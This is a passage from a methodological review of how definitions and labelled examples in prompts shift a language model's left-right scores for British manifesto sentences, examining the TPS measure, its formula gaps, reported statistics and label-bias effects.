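The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is zero when the context changes nothing and positive otherwise, so it shows how much the distribution changed but not in which direction. The table applies the measures to the worked example, with a target of 2. It also includes a mirror image of the definition's effect, in which the same amounts of probability move to the right instead of the left.

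| Prompt | Probabilities of 1 to 5 | Top answer | KL score | BasicTPS | Ordinal TPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.05, 0.20, 0.50, 0.20, 0.05 | 3 | – | – | – |
| With definition | 0.05, 0.30, 0.45, 0.15, 0.05 | 3 | 0.031 | 0.10 | 0.0375 |
| Mirror image | 0.05, 0.15, 0.45, 0.30, 0.05 | 3 | 0.031 | −0.05 | −0.0375 |
| With labelled examples | 0.02, 0.13, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10 | 3 | 0.069 | −0.07 | −0.0675 |

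The definition and its mirror image have the same KL score, although one helps and the other does harm. By this measure the labelled examples are the most "persuasive" of the three, but only in the sense that they changed the distribution most. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) uses a related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. It also doesn't show the direction of the change.

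A researcher who only wants to know whether a change of wording matters can still use the older score, since it needs no correct answer. Measuring movement towards expert judgement depends on expert labels, and the result is only as reliable as those labels.

### How well has TPS been tested?

Nguyen and colleagues began with 500 questions about official languages. They put a false statement before each question, for example that the official language of Brazil is French, and made the false answer the target. BasicTPS was generally higher when the model, Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct, gave the false answer. This is expected, since BasicTPS rises with the probability of that answer. In some cases BasicTPS was high even though the model did not give the false answer, so the context had made that answer much more probable but not the most probable.

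They also tested 100 words with four meanings each, such as "run", using sentences that made one meaning clear. TPS towards the intended meaning was significantly above zero for all but 31 of the 400 meanings, and TPS towards the other meanings was always significantly below zero.

The strongest evidence that TPS can detect an effect that the top answer doesn't show comes from film ratings. Each model rated films from 0 to 9 after reading ten invented reviews, nine positive and one negative. TPS showed that the negative review had an unusually large effect when it came first or last, but the top ratings did not show this pattern. The TPS pattern held for four sizes of Qwen-2.5 but was less clear for Gemma, a model from Google. These tests show that TPS responds sensibly to context, but none of them had an independent measure of how strongly a context should pull.

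### Reading only the next token

In principle, TPS compares the probabilities of complete answers. Calculating these for every possible answer would take too much computing, so Nguyen and colleagues use only the probabilities of the next token. This is reasonable for a scale from 1 to 5, where every answer is a single digit. On a scale from 0 to 10, a model that writes numbers digit by digit starts both 1 and 10 with the same token. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) handles two-digit answers by multiplying the probability of the first digit by that of the second given the first, and counts a single digit as an answer only if the model stops there.

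The next token may also not be the start of a score. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) points out that a model might begin with a phrase such as "My answer is". *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right. The allowed answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one example, Qwen3-4B put almost all its probability on "A" and only about five trillionths on the five allowed numbers, because it was about to answer the quoted question before making its forecast. A program that reads only the probabilities of the allowed numbers would still compute a forecast from that tiny remainder.

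Manifesto sentences rarely contain instructions, so this exact mistake is unlikely in political scoring, but a problem with spaces is more plausible. Guo and colleagues also examined a prompt that asks for a rating from 1 to 5 and ends with "Coherence:". Qwen3-4B put only about 0.00001 of its probability on the five digits because the likely next token was a space. When the researchers included the space in each answer, the total rose to 0.99, but all five answers then began with the same token, so the first token could not distinguish between them. The political prompts of Nguyen and colleagues end similarly, with "LABEL:". Whether a space comes next depends on the model and on the formatting around the prompt, since many chat models receive a line break before they answer.

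TPS, like the probability-weighted mean, adds little information beyond the top answer when a model puts nearly all its probability on one score. Ordinal TPS on a five-point scale is then close to zero or to a multiple of 0.25. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found this concentration in instruction-tuned models answering opinion surveys, in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*.

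Asking the model to write out its probabilities as percentages usually gives a wider spread, but the stated percentages can differ from the probabilities that determine its answer. When Liu and colleagues compared the two on questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, the most likely answer was the same for only 56 to 68 per cent of questions, depending on the model and the prompt.

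TPS also requires a finite list of possible answers, such as scores from 1 to 5. If the model instead writes a paragraph explaining where a sentence falls on the scale, the researcher has to sort the possible explanations into a limited number of categories before calculating TPS.

### Probability outside the scale

Under any prompt, the model will give some probability to tokens that are not scores, such as "The" or a space. The ordinal formula, as Nguyen and colleagues print it, applies the normal penalty for moving probability between two answers when both are on the scale, and no penalty otherwise. Probability outside the scale can therefore move to the expert label without penalty. Taken literally, the formula would give a model certain to begin its answer with "The" a distance of zero, the best possible result.

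This could bias a comparison between a basic prompt and one with labelled examples. Suppose that under the basic prompt the model puts 0.80 of its probability on the five scores, in the same proportions as in the worked example, and 0.20 on other tokens. The printed formula gives a distance of 0.80 × 0.275 = 0.22. Suppose also that adding the examples makes the model answer only with one of the five scores, in the same proportions. The distance rises to 0.275 and TPS is −0.055. The examples seem to have moved the model's scores away from the experts' scores, although they changed only the format of its answers.

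This bias is inferred from the printed formula, and the program behind the experiment may work differently. The printed formula for BasicTPS, for example, mistakenly puts the two answers in the opposite order from the description in words, and a program that followed it exactly would make every distance zero.

Earlier research shows that examples can teach a model the format of an answer. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) found that a single example showing the answer choices sharply raised the probability the model gave to those choices, often without making it more accurate. In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave four models five examples each on a range of classification tasks. The examples corrected the format of nearly all the answers that had been in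 the wrong one, but the models became little better at telling the categories apart.

The effect may still be small in the political experiment, because the basic prompt already specifies a score between 1 and 5 with no explanation. Long and colleagues found that detailed instructions about the allowed labels worked about as well as examples. Even so, a shift of 0.055 would matter, because it is close to the largest average effects that Nguyen and colleagues report for political sentences.

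The bias could also favour the examples. In the few-shot prompts, each example shows a space between "LABEL:" and the score. If this makes the model more likely to write a space first, it assigns less probability to the digits, and the printed formula gives a shorter distance.

Publishing the total probability on the five scores under each prompt would show how serious the problem is. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, reports such a total separately and then divides each number's probability by it. In the example above, the same division would make both distances 0.275 and TPS zero, which is correct when only the format changes. Giving probability outside the scale the maximum penalty of 1 would work less well, because the examples would receive a TPS of 0.145 just for teaching the format.

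Dividing by the valid answers' total probability is unreliable when that total is tiny. Guo and colleagues did this, and their forecasts of which questions a reader would answer correctly were no better than chance. The forecasts improved somewhat when the researchers started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number naturally came next. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* excludes cases where the valid answers have less than 0.90 of the probability.

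## Do definitions and labelled examples change the scores of economic and social sentences?

Adding definitions or labelled examples to a prompt changes a model's scores, but does not reliably bring them closer to the experts' scores. When Nguyen and colleagues added technical definitions to a basic prompt, the scores moved closer to the experts' by only a few hundredths of a point on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding five labelled examples had a larger effect. It moved the scores for social policy about a quarter of a point closer to the experts' scores, but moved those for economic policy slightly more than a quarter of a point further away.

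### How the experiment worked

Researchers who copy a codebook's definitions into a prompt expect the model to apply the experts' meaning of "left" and "right" instead of its own. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know to what extent it does.

Their sentences came from the 18 British manifestos that experts had scored for Benoit and colleagues. They kept a sentence only if at least three experts had scored it and the standard deviation of those scores, which is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average, was at most 0.5. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 3 would pass, but scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would not. If a sentence had only three scores, the experts may have had to agree exactly, because the standard deviation of 2, 2 and 3 is 0.47 by one common formula but 0.58 by another.

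This left 3,623 economic sentences and 785 social ones. The imbalance comes mainly from the manifestos, which contain many more economic sentences. Benoit and colleagues report that at least three of the six experts classed 2,480 sentences in the 1987 and 1997 manifestos as economic and only 599 as social.

The filter makes the labels fairly reliable, but it also removes the sentences for which a definition might matter most. Experts who disagree about whether a "more efficient" public sector is a left-wing or right-wing aim may disagree partly about where the boundary lies, which a definition could clarify. However, such sentences have no trustworthy label to compare with the model's answer.

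For each policy area, Nguyen and colleagues wrote a basic prompt, a technical prompt with a long definition, and a few-shot prompt with five labelled examples and no definition. They picked the examples at random and used the same five for every economic sentence and another five for every social sentence.

Nguyen and colleagues scored the sentences with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. For each sentence, they calculated one TPS for the definition and one for the examples.

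The experts had more information than the model. Benoit and colleagues gave them both definitions and labelled examples, and the experts could also read the neighbouring sentences. The model received either a definition or examples, but not both, and it received each sentence without its context. If a sentence opens with "This will", an expert who has just read the previous sentence may know what "this" refers to, but the model can't work that out from a definition of "left".

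### Results

The table gives the average TPS for each addition to the basic prompt. A positive number means the answers moved towards the expert labels.

| Addition to the basic prompt | Policy area | Sentences | Mean TPS | Movement in scale points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical definition | Social | 785 | 0.011 | 0.04 |
| Technical definition | Economic | 3,623 | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| Five labelled examples | Social | 785 | 0.062 | 0.25 |
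| Five labelled examples | Economic | 3,623 | −0.072 | −0.29 |

The last column shows TPS multiplied by 4, the distance from one end of the scale to the other. This assumes that the program divided the gaps between scores by 4. Nguyen and colleagues give the formula only for film ratings from 0 to 9, where the divisor is 9. If the program also divided by 9 for the political sentences, the four movements would be 0.10, 0.14, 0.56 and −0.65 points.

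With a divisor of 4, the definition improved the social policy scores by as much as if 35 of the 785 sentences had moved one full point closer to their labels and the rest had not changed. The examples made the economic policy scores worse on average, by as much as if about 1,040 of the 3,623 sentences had moved one full point further from their labels, even though the examples came from the same collection of manifestos and were labelled by the same group of experts.

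TPS measures only movement towards or away from the labels, so the economic result does not show that the examples made the model place economic sentences further to the right. Checking that would require the average prompt shift.

### A problem with the reported spreads

Nguyen and colleagues report how much TPS varied between sentences next to each mean, and label these figures σ², the symbol for variance (the square of the standard deviation). They also state that all four means differ significantly from zero, with p-values near zero. For the social definition, the variance label and the claim of significance cannot both be correct.

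The usual test divides the mean by its standard error:

t = mean / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of TPS and n is the number of sentences. If 0.095 is the variance for the social definition, s is √0.095, or 0.308, and the standard error is 0.308 / √785 = 0.011. The mean is also 0.011, so t is 1.0. Chance alone would produce a mean at least that far from zero about one time in three, so the mean would not be significant. If 0.095 is instead the standard deviation, the standard error is 0.0034 and t is 3.2. Chance alone would produce a mean at least that far from zero about once in 800 times.

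| Addition and policy area | Reported spread | t if the spread is a variance | t if it is a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition, social | 0.095 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Definition, economic | 0.058 | 4.0 | 16.6 |
| Examples, social | 0.175 | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| Examples, economic | 0.124 | −12.3 | −34.9 |

If the spreads are standard deviations, all four results fit the claim of significance and the movements are more believable. Under the other reading, the examples would have changed a typical social sentence's distance from its label by about 1.7 points, which is a lot on a scale that spans only four points.

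The most likely explanation is that the paper uses the wrong symbol. It has similar errors elsewhere, such as a heading that describes the manifesto prompts as prompts for congressional tweets. But this check only compares the published numbers with one another, and the sentence-by-sentence results would show whether the symbol is wrong. If the spreads are variances, there is no good evidence that the social definition had any average effect, though the other three results would still hold.

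As standard deviations, the spreads are about 0.4 points for the social definition, 0.2 for the economic definition, 0.7 for the social examples and 0.5 for the economic examples. Each is larger than the corresponding average change in score, and for the social definition it is almost nine times as large. A definition can therefore change the scores of individual sentences even when the average change is small.

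### Why the error fell when the average barely moved

The definition looks more useful when error is measured by root mean squared error (RMSE). Nguyen and colleagues report that it reduced RMSE on social sentences from 0.99 to 0.88, or 11 per cent. The average distance from the labels fell by only about 0.04 points.

One possible reason is that RMSE squares each error, so large errors count for much more. Reducing an error from two points to one lowers the squared error from 4 to 1, while turning a correct score into a one-point error raises it only from 0 to 1. In TPS, the two changes cancel out.

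A made-up example shows that this could account for both figures. Suppose the definition moves 64 of the 785 social sentences from two points off to one point off, moves 29 from exactly right to one point off, and leaves the other 692 unchanged. The total distance falls by 64 − 29 = 35 points, or 0.045 points per sentence, which gives a mean TPS of 0.011. The total squared error falls by 64 × 3 − 29 = 163, or 0.21 per sentence, which lowers the mean squared error from 0.98 to 0.77 and the RMSE from 0.99 to 0.88. The standard deviation of TPS here is about 0.085, not far from the reported 0.095.

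The two measures may also use different parts of the model's output. TPS uses the whole answer distribution, but Nguyen and colleagues do not specify which score they used for the RMSE. If they used the top answer, very small shifts in probability could have reduced the error a lot. For example, a sentence might have an expert label of 2, while the model gives a probability of 0.51 to a score of 3 and 0.49 to a score of 2. If the definition reverses those two probabilities, the top answer goes from one point away to correct, but TPS is only 0.005. About 160 such swaps would explain the whole fall in RMSE but add only 0.001 to the mean TPS.

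In the invented pattern, the definition removes serious mistakes and introduces fewer, milder ones, a change most researchers would gladly accept. With near-ties, the model's answers have hardly changed, and the improvement depends on which of two almost equally probable scores is slightly more probable. The published figures are compatible with either account or a mixture.

We also can't tell from the reported mean and standard deviation how often the definition made scores worse. In the invented pattern, only 4 per cent of the social sentences move away from their labels, but about 45 per cent would if the movements followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation. Nguyen and colleagues describe the definition's influence as inconsistent across sentences, and the large spread supports that.

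Even an RMSE of 0.88 is poor for these sentences. The filter kept only sentences on which the experts' standard deviation was 0.5 or less, so the model was typically much further from the experts' average than the experts were. If nearly all the labels lie between 2 and 4, a program that answered 3 every time would have an RMSE of at most about 1. The basic prompt's RMSE of 0.99 may therefore be little better than that program's, depending on how many labels lie at 3 or at the ends of the scale.

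The paper gives no comparable error for the economic sentences or for the few-shot prompts. The examples could in principle have moved the average economic answer away from its label and still reduced the number of large errors.

### What the definitions contain

Nguyen and colleagues took the definitions from Le Mens and Gallego. The economic definition covers eight groups of subjects and the social definition covers three.

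The economic text has only a harmless slip, "low levels of levels of services". In the social text, the list of policies that liberals favour mistakenly begins with "Recording the contents of political text on economic and social scales", which describes the researchers' own task. The same line is in the supplement by Le Mens and Gallego, so Nguyen and colleagues seem to have copied it along with the rest. It probably did little damage, because manifestos are unlikely to contain a similar proposal.

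A mismatch between the labels in the definition and those on the scale could matter more. The social definition explains "liberal" and "conservative", the two ends of the scale that Le Mens and Gallego used. Nguyen and colleagues kept the definition but asked for a score from "extremely left" to "extremely right", without stating in the prompt that liberal means left.

A model trained on a lot of American text will probably connect "liberal" with left and "conservative" with right. But in Britain "Conservative" is also the name of a party whose manifestos are in the collection, and in much of Europe a "liberal" favours free markets, a right-wing position on the economy. The definition may have helped less than it could have because the two pairs of words don't always match.

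If the mismatch did much harm, the definition should have helped less on social policy than on economic policy. It helped slightly less, with a gain of 0.011 on social policy and 0.016 on economic policy. If the spreads are standard deviations, the difference of 0.005 has a standard error of about 0.0035, so it could easily be due to chance. A direct test of the mismatch would replace "liberal" and "conservative" in the definition with "left" and "right" and change nothing else.

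Both definitions might have small effects for a simpler reason. They describe the direction of each side's policies, which a model trained on millions of political texts has very likely learned already. They contain almost nothing about degree, so they have no rule for the harder decision of whether a complaint about "government underfunding" of the health service deserves a 1 or a 2.

The names of the end points add to this difficulty. The experts' economic scale ran from "very left" to "very right", while the scale in the prompts runs from "extremely left" to "extremely right" and doesn't describe the middle. A policy can be very left-wing without being extremely so, so a model that follows the wording closely might answer 2 where an expert chose the lowest score. Adding the definition does not correct this, because all three prompts use the same end points.

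Le Mens and Gallego had already tried these definitions on whole manifestos. The best models agreed very closely with the experts without any description of the policy area, and adding one gave similar results. This is consistent with a small average effect, but their test could not have detected much else because it used correlations for whole manifestos.

Neither experiment shows that the models used the content of the definitions. The economic definition adds well over a hundred words to the prompt, and any long addition might change the answer distribution a little. Replacing the definition with an equally long, irrelevant passage would test this. A more revealing test would swap the two sides, so that the definition attributed low taxes to the left and strong unions to the right. If the model relied on the definition, its scores should move towards the opposite side of the scale. Scores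 that hardly moved would mean that the model was relying on what it had already learned about left and right rather than on the definition.

### Why the examples helped on social policy and hurt on economic policy

The two results for labelled examples, 0.062 and −0.072, differ by 0.134, or about half a point on the scale. This difference is far too large to come from chance selection of sentences. Its standard error is about 0.007 if the spreads are standard deviations, and about 0.016 even if they are variances.

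Having only 785 social sentences makes their average less precise, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.050 to 0.074, but does not systematically raise or lower it. The smaller sample does not explain why TPS varied more among social sentences either, because a standard deviation does not systematically grow as the sample gets smaller.

The wording of the scale may explain part of the gain on social policy. The experts had scored these sentences from liberal to conservative, while the basic prompt used left and right. If the model did not reliably match the two scales, the examples could have helped by showing that a promise of non-discriminatory immigration policy counts as a 2. They would help less on economic policy, where "left" and "right" are the usual words. But this does not explain why the examples made the economic scores worse.

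The mix of topics might explain why the examples harmed the scores of economic sentences. These sentences cover taxes, hospitals, schools, interest rates, regulation and unions, and five examples can illustrate only a few of these topics. A model might pick up a pattern from one topic and apply it wrongly to another. Social sentences also vary, but their definition covers fewer subjects. Researchers could test this idea without new human coding, because the Manifesto Project has already sorted the same manifestos into its 56 categories. They could calculate the mean TPS for each topic and check whether the harm was concentrated in topics that the examples left out.

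The model's economic scores may already have been close to the labels under the basic prompt, leaving less room for improvement than on social policy, where the RMSE started at 0.99. Nguyen and colleagues report only the change in average distance, not the average distance under the basic prompt, which would show whether the two policy areas started at different distances from the labels.

The formula's treatment of probability outside the scale is a less likely explanation for the difference. Both few-shot prompts have the same layout, so they should affect the answer format in much the same way, and an error that shifts both averages equally doesn't change the 0.134 difference between them.

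The simplest explanation is that the two prompts contained different examples. Four of the five social examples are labelled 2, while the economic ones range from 2 to 4. When Nguyen and colleagues switched from social to economic policy, they changed both the sentences the model had to score and the examples it received as guidance. The difference may therefore be due to those ten examples and have little to do with the policy area. Separating the effect of the examples from that of the policy area would require many different sets of examples for each area.

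### One model and one draw of examples

The economic result shows that expert-labelled examples do not always bring a model closer to the experts. It is much weaker evidence that examples usually make economic scoring worse, because the significance test covers only one kind of uncertainty.

The test treats the 3,623 sentences as a sample and the five examples as fixed. A t of −34.9 means that another large batch of similar sentences, scored by the same model with the same five examples, would almost certainly give a negative average. The test does not show what would happen with five other examples.

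If a researcher repeated the experiment with 50 random sets of examples, the 50 mean TPS values might centre on zero with a standard deviation of 0.08. A mean of −0.072 would then be ordinary, and the next set might well have helped. If the means instead centred on −0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.01, nearly every set would do harm. A researcher who tests only one set cannot tell which of these is the case, however many sentences the model scores with it.

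Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully chosen set of examples might have had more influence, but they note that using a single random set is common practice, citing Licht and colleagues. Their design therefore realistically shows what can go wrong in an ordinary project, where a researcher might pick five examples once and never check them against expert scores.

The result is also limited to one model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their film-review experiments with Llama and Gemma models, but not their scoring of the political sentences. A stronger model might make better use of a definition, which would raise TPS, but it might also start closer to the expert labels, which would leave less to gain and lower TPS. It is therefore hard to predict from this experiment whether the averages would rise or fall with a current model.

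## Why can labelled examples pull scores away from expert judgement?

Labelled examples show a language model the format of an answer, suggest how common each score is, and link kinds of content to scores. Researchers mostly want the model to learn the link between content and score. But the model may also favour the scores that appear most often in the prompt, or those that appear last. Either tendency can move its answers away from the experts' even when every example is labelled correctly.

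Whether the labels in the examples are correct can matter little. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance only slightly. The models gained more from seeing the format, the set of possible labels and the kind of text to expect. In the political experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the basic prompt had already made the format clear, so the more likely influences are how often each score appeared in the examples and what the sentences said.

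### Common labels and recent labels

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) described two ways in which labels alone affect a model's answers. The model tends to give the answer that appears most often among the examples (majority-label bias) and to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt (recency bias).

Researchers showed four short film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, to a small version of GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, and asked it to classify new reviews. After three positive examples followed by one negative example, the model called nearly 90 per cent of the new reviews negative, so the last label outweighed the three before it. In one case, changing only the order of four examples moved accuracy from 54.3 per cent, close to guessing, to 93.4 per cent.

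Zhao and colleagues also measured the bias by replacing the review with "N/A", which has no content to classify. After one negative and one positive example, an unbiased model should give each answer a probability of 50 per cent, but GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8 per cent.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, also found that the order of the labelled examples could make the difference between near-record accuracy and random guessing. An order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another, so researchers could not rely on a single order for every model.

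### Do newer models still do this?

The order of the examples seems to matter less now, but it still affects accuracy. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each, on tasks such as sorting news by topic and solving mathematics problems. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points when they changed the order and 2.3 when they changed the examples. For Qwen2.5-7B, the model size in the political experiment, the figures were 1.2 and 1.6. GPT-5 nano, a newer model, was less stable, at 2.3 and 2.0.

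These figures may understate the risk of using a small, unbalanced set of examples. Li and colleagues used 8 to 28 examples per prompt, and for classification they drew them from collections with equal numbers of examples in each category.

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested unbalanced sets of labelled examples. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether answers to questions about videos were correct, and varied the four labelled examples while keeping the answers fixed. In one collection of 200 answers, human judges accepted 56.5 per cent. The model accepted between 55 and 58 per cent when one or two of the examples were labelled "yes", but 86 per cent when three were. In a second collection, the model accepted 83 per cent with three "yes" examples, while human judges accepted 63.5 per cent.

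Three "no" labels did not lower scores by as much as three "yes" labels raised them. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already tended to accept answers, so "yes" examples reinforced this tendency while "no" examples worked against it. The size of the effect is uncertain because only one set of examples had three "yes" labels, and that set also had a different mix of questions.

In other models, the bias can work in both directions. *BiasICL* (2025) reports tests in which models checked medical images for signs of disease. The models' rate of positive answers rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples.

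Larger models and those trained to follow instructions appear less prone to majority-label and recency effects, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025). Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct has been trained to follow instructions but is small, so these effects could plausibly have changed its political scores. None of these studies used a five-point political scale, so they don't measure how large the change would be.

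### The ten examples in the political experiment

Nguyen and colleagues printed both few-shot prompts in full. The table summarises the examples in the order the model read them.

| Position | Economic example | Expert label | Social example | Expert label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Encouraging partnership with government and private enterprise | 4 | Helping refugees integrate and find work | 2 |
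| 2 | A report on the breakdown of democracy in some councils | 4 | Making immigration policy non-discriminatory | 2 |
| 3 | Leaving income tax rates unchanged | 3 | Making pensions fairer to women | 2 |
| 4 | A review to encourage more students into higher education | 2 | Britain having less violent crime than similar countries | 3 |
| 5 | Rising demand and underfunding in the health service | 2 | More education and training for prisoners | 2 |
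| Mean | | 3.0 | | 2.2 |

The two economic examples labelled 4 are poor guides to right-wing economic policy. One begins "To achieve that, we have encouraged them", which is unclear without the previous sentence. The other concerns the Widdicombe Report, an inquiry into the conduct of local councils, and does not mention tax, spending or regulation. The inquiry reported in 1986, so the sentence probably comes from the Conservatives' 1987 manifesto, where it may have introduced an argument for curbing councils' powers. The experts could have scored it with that argument in mind.

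A model given only the sentence might infer that criticism of public bodies is right-wing, although the last example also describes a public service in trouble and is labelled 2. None of the five examples mentions a clearly right-wing policy, such as cutting taxes or selling a state-owned company, and neither prompt includes a sentence labelled 1 or 5.

The mix of labels in the economic examples may also have done some harm. There are two 2s, two 4s and only one 3, so majority-label bias would move probability from 3 to 2 and 4. If equal amounts moved each way, the average distance from the label would not change for sentences labelled 2 or 4, and only sentences labelled 3 would be harmed. If half the economic sentences were labelled 3, the examples would have to move 0.58 of the probability away from 3 to produce the average TPS of −0.072. That is a very large movement, so this explanation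 is probably incomplete.

The order of the labels could matter too. They run from right-wing to left-wing and end with two 2s, so recency bias would move economic scores to the left. But if 4s are much rarer among the experts' economic scores than in the prompt, the examples could move scores to the right by making 4 seem common. The published averages don't show which effect was stronger.

On social policy, both biases push the model towards a score of 2, because four of the five example labels are 2, including the last. The examples may therefore have improved the social policy scores without improving how the model interprets the sentences.

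Suppose they moved every social score half a point to the left, whatever the sentence was about. If the expert label was to the left of the model's score for three quarters of the sentences and to the right for the others, and no score moved past its label, the average distance would fall by

0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25 points

This is about the size of the improvement on social policy. With the proportions reversed, the same half-point shift would make the scores 0.25 points worse, close to the 0.29-point loss on economic policy. Examples that shift every score regardless of the sentence can therefore seem to have taught the model well or badly, depending on where its scores started.

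### How to find the cause

The simplest way to check whether the social examples taught the model something about social policy, or merely made it more likely to answer 2, is to average TPS separately for each expert label, which requires no new answers from the model. If the model learned about social policy, the scores for right-wing sentences, such as promises to build more prisons, should also have moved closer to their expert labels, whereas a general shift towards 2 should have moved them further away.

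*Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) uses a similar check for models that judge whether reasoning steps are correct. Most of the steps were correct, both in the examples and among those to be judged, so a model could achieve high accuracy by always answering "correct". The paper therefore averages accuracy on correct steps with accuracy on incorrect ones. In one comparison, few-shot prompting rejected 42 of 104 incorrect steps, while the paper's method rejected 93.

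Other checks require changing the prompt:

- **Remove the sentence.** A researcher can put "N/A" in place of the manifesto sentence and compare the answer distributions under the basic and few-shot prompts. Any difference must come from the examples. Zhao and colleagues went further and rescaled the probabilities so that "N/A" received every answer equally often, but this is a questionable correction on a left-right scale, where 3 may be the sensible score for an empty text.
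- **Reorder the examples.** Reversing the economic examples would put the two 4s at the end. If the average score then moved to the right, recency bias would be a likely cause.
- **Shuffle the labels.** Reassigning the same five labels among the same five sentences keeps the frequencies but breaks the link between content and score. If the results hardly changed, the model was probably making little use of that link. The economic labels can be arranged in 30 ways. The social labels allow only five, and at least three sentences keep their original label in each, so shuffling them would reveal little.
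- **Balance the labels.** A balanced set would have one example for each score from 1 to 5. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) recommends balanced examples after finding that their mix significantly changed how accurately a model predicted people's means of transport. Balance is not neutral, though. If experts rarely give a sentence a 1 or a 5, a balanced set makes extreme scores look more common than they are.

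One set of examples is not enough to test any of these. When Ahmad and colleagues put a single example in the prompt, accuracy on one collection ranged from 53.1 to 71.2 per cent across five random draws of the example. The best draw appeared to improve accuracy by 16 points over a prompt with no example, but the average improvement across all five was 5.9 points, which could have been due to chance.

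The design that Li and colleagues used would suit the manifesto sentences well because it would separate the effect of the examples from the effect of their order. Using ten sets of examples for each policy area, each in ten orders, would require 440,800 scores for the 4,408 sentences. That is practical with a model as small as Qwen-2.5-7B, which researchers can run on their own computers.

### When examples help

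Random examples often help a model rank texts. Licht and colleagues compared prompts with no examples to prompts with five random ones on their three scales. The table shows the results for two small models, using probability-weighted scores. The last column gives the root mean squared error.

| Scoring model | Scale | Rank correlation, none → five | Error, none → five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Fear of immigration | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.40 → 0.26 |
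| Qwen-2.5-7B | Negative advertising | 0.85 → 0.87 | 0.19 → 0.20 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Grandstanding | 0.58 → 0.57 | 0.22 → 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fear of immigration | 0.68 → 0.78 | 0.18 → 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Negative advertising | 0.82 → 0.90 | 0.24 → 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Grandstanding | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.16 → 0.39 |

The examples improved the ranking in five of the six cases but increased the error in four. On grandstanding, Llama ranked the speeches slightly better, but its error more than doubled. This can happen when examples shift or stretch all the scores together, which they might do by giving the model a misleading impression of which scores are common.

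The same could have happened with economic policy in the manifesto experiment. The examples might have helped the model put the sentences in the right order while moving its scores further from the labels.

Licht and colleagues found that choosing examples to mark different points on the scale did not consistently work better than using five random examples, even though it shows the model what a low, middle or high score looks like.

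Balanced labels don't guarantee an improvement either. In *Online Appendix for Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues reran their test, in which a model picks which of two European parties is further right, using parties from 2009 and adding four solved pairs to GPT-3.5's prompt. The correct answer was the first party in two pairs and the second party in the other two. The correlation with expert placements fell from 0.78 to 0.44. It also fell from 0.58 to 0.39 with voters' placements, and from 0.44 to 0.25 with positions based on coded manifestos.

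An uneven mix of labels can't explain that decline. The result comes from one set of examples and an old model, so it may not apply more widely. The examples also gave limited help, since knowing that the UK Independence Party is to the right of the Greens reveals little about where a Slovak party stands.

*Whose Side Are You On?* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra, 2025) had more success by choosing different examples for each text. Its models classified news articles and YouTube videos as liberal, neutral or conservative. For each one, a program searched a labelled collection for examples that together covered its main subjects, and took equal numbers from the three categories. For a headline about Facebook and Twitter removing a Trump video about COVID-19, the program found other headlines about Trump, the virus and social media companies.

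When GPT-4o saw only the titles, adding 12 such examples raised its accuracy from 64 to 69 per cent on the videos, from 69 to 74 per cent on one collection of news articles and from 50 to 55 per cent on another. Llama 2 gained 11 or 12 points from four examples, but with 12 it lost some of that gain on two of the three collections.

Haroon and colleagues also compared chosen and random examples, using eight at a time with Mistral-7B, a small model.

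| Examples in the prompt | YouTube videos | Ad Fontes articles | AllSides articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, titles only | 61% | 57% | 44% |
| Eight random | 52% | 49% | 39% |
| Eight chosen | 61% | 57% | 42% |

The chosen examples were clearly better than the random ones, but no better than using no examples. The random examples seem to have made Mistral 5 to 9 points less accurate, and careful selection mostly avoided that loss. This assumes that the comparison of examples also used only titles. The paper does not specify this, but the accuracies are close to its other title-only results. The chosen examples were both balanced and relevant to the text, so the comparison can't show how much balance contributed.

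The method requires a collection of labelled texts to choose from, but the collection doesn't have to be very large. When GPT-4o was given eight examples chosen from only 500 candidates, its accuracy was within three points of its accuracy with the full collections. Researchers who work on the British manifestos already have thousands of scored sentences, so they could choose relevant examples for each new sentence instead of using the same five every time.

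Even when added information raises average accuracy, the model may be relying on a shortcut. Haroon and colleagues found that naming the publisher often helped more than adding examples, because many articles match their outlet's politics. They then tested GPT-4o on 21 liberal or neutral videos from conservative channels. It classified about 45 per cent correctly from the title alone, but none when the prompt also named the channel.

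## Do other changes of wording or scale move political scores?

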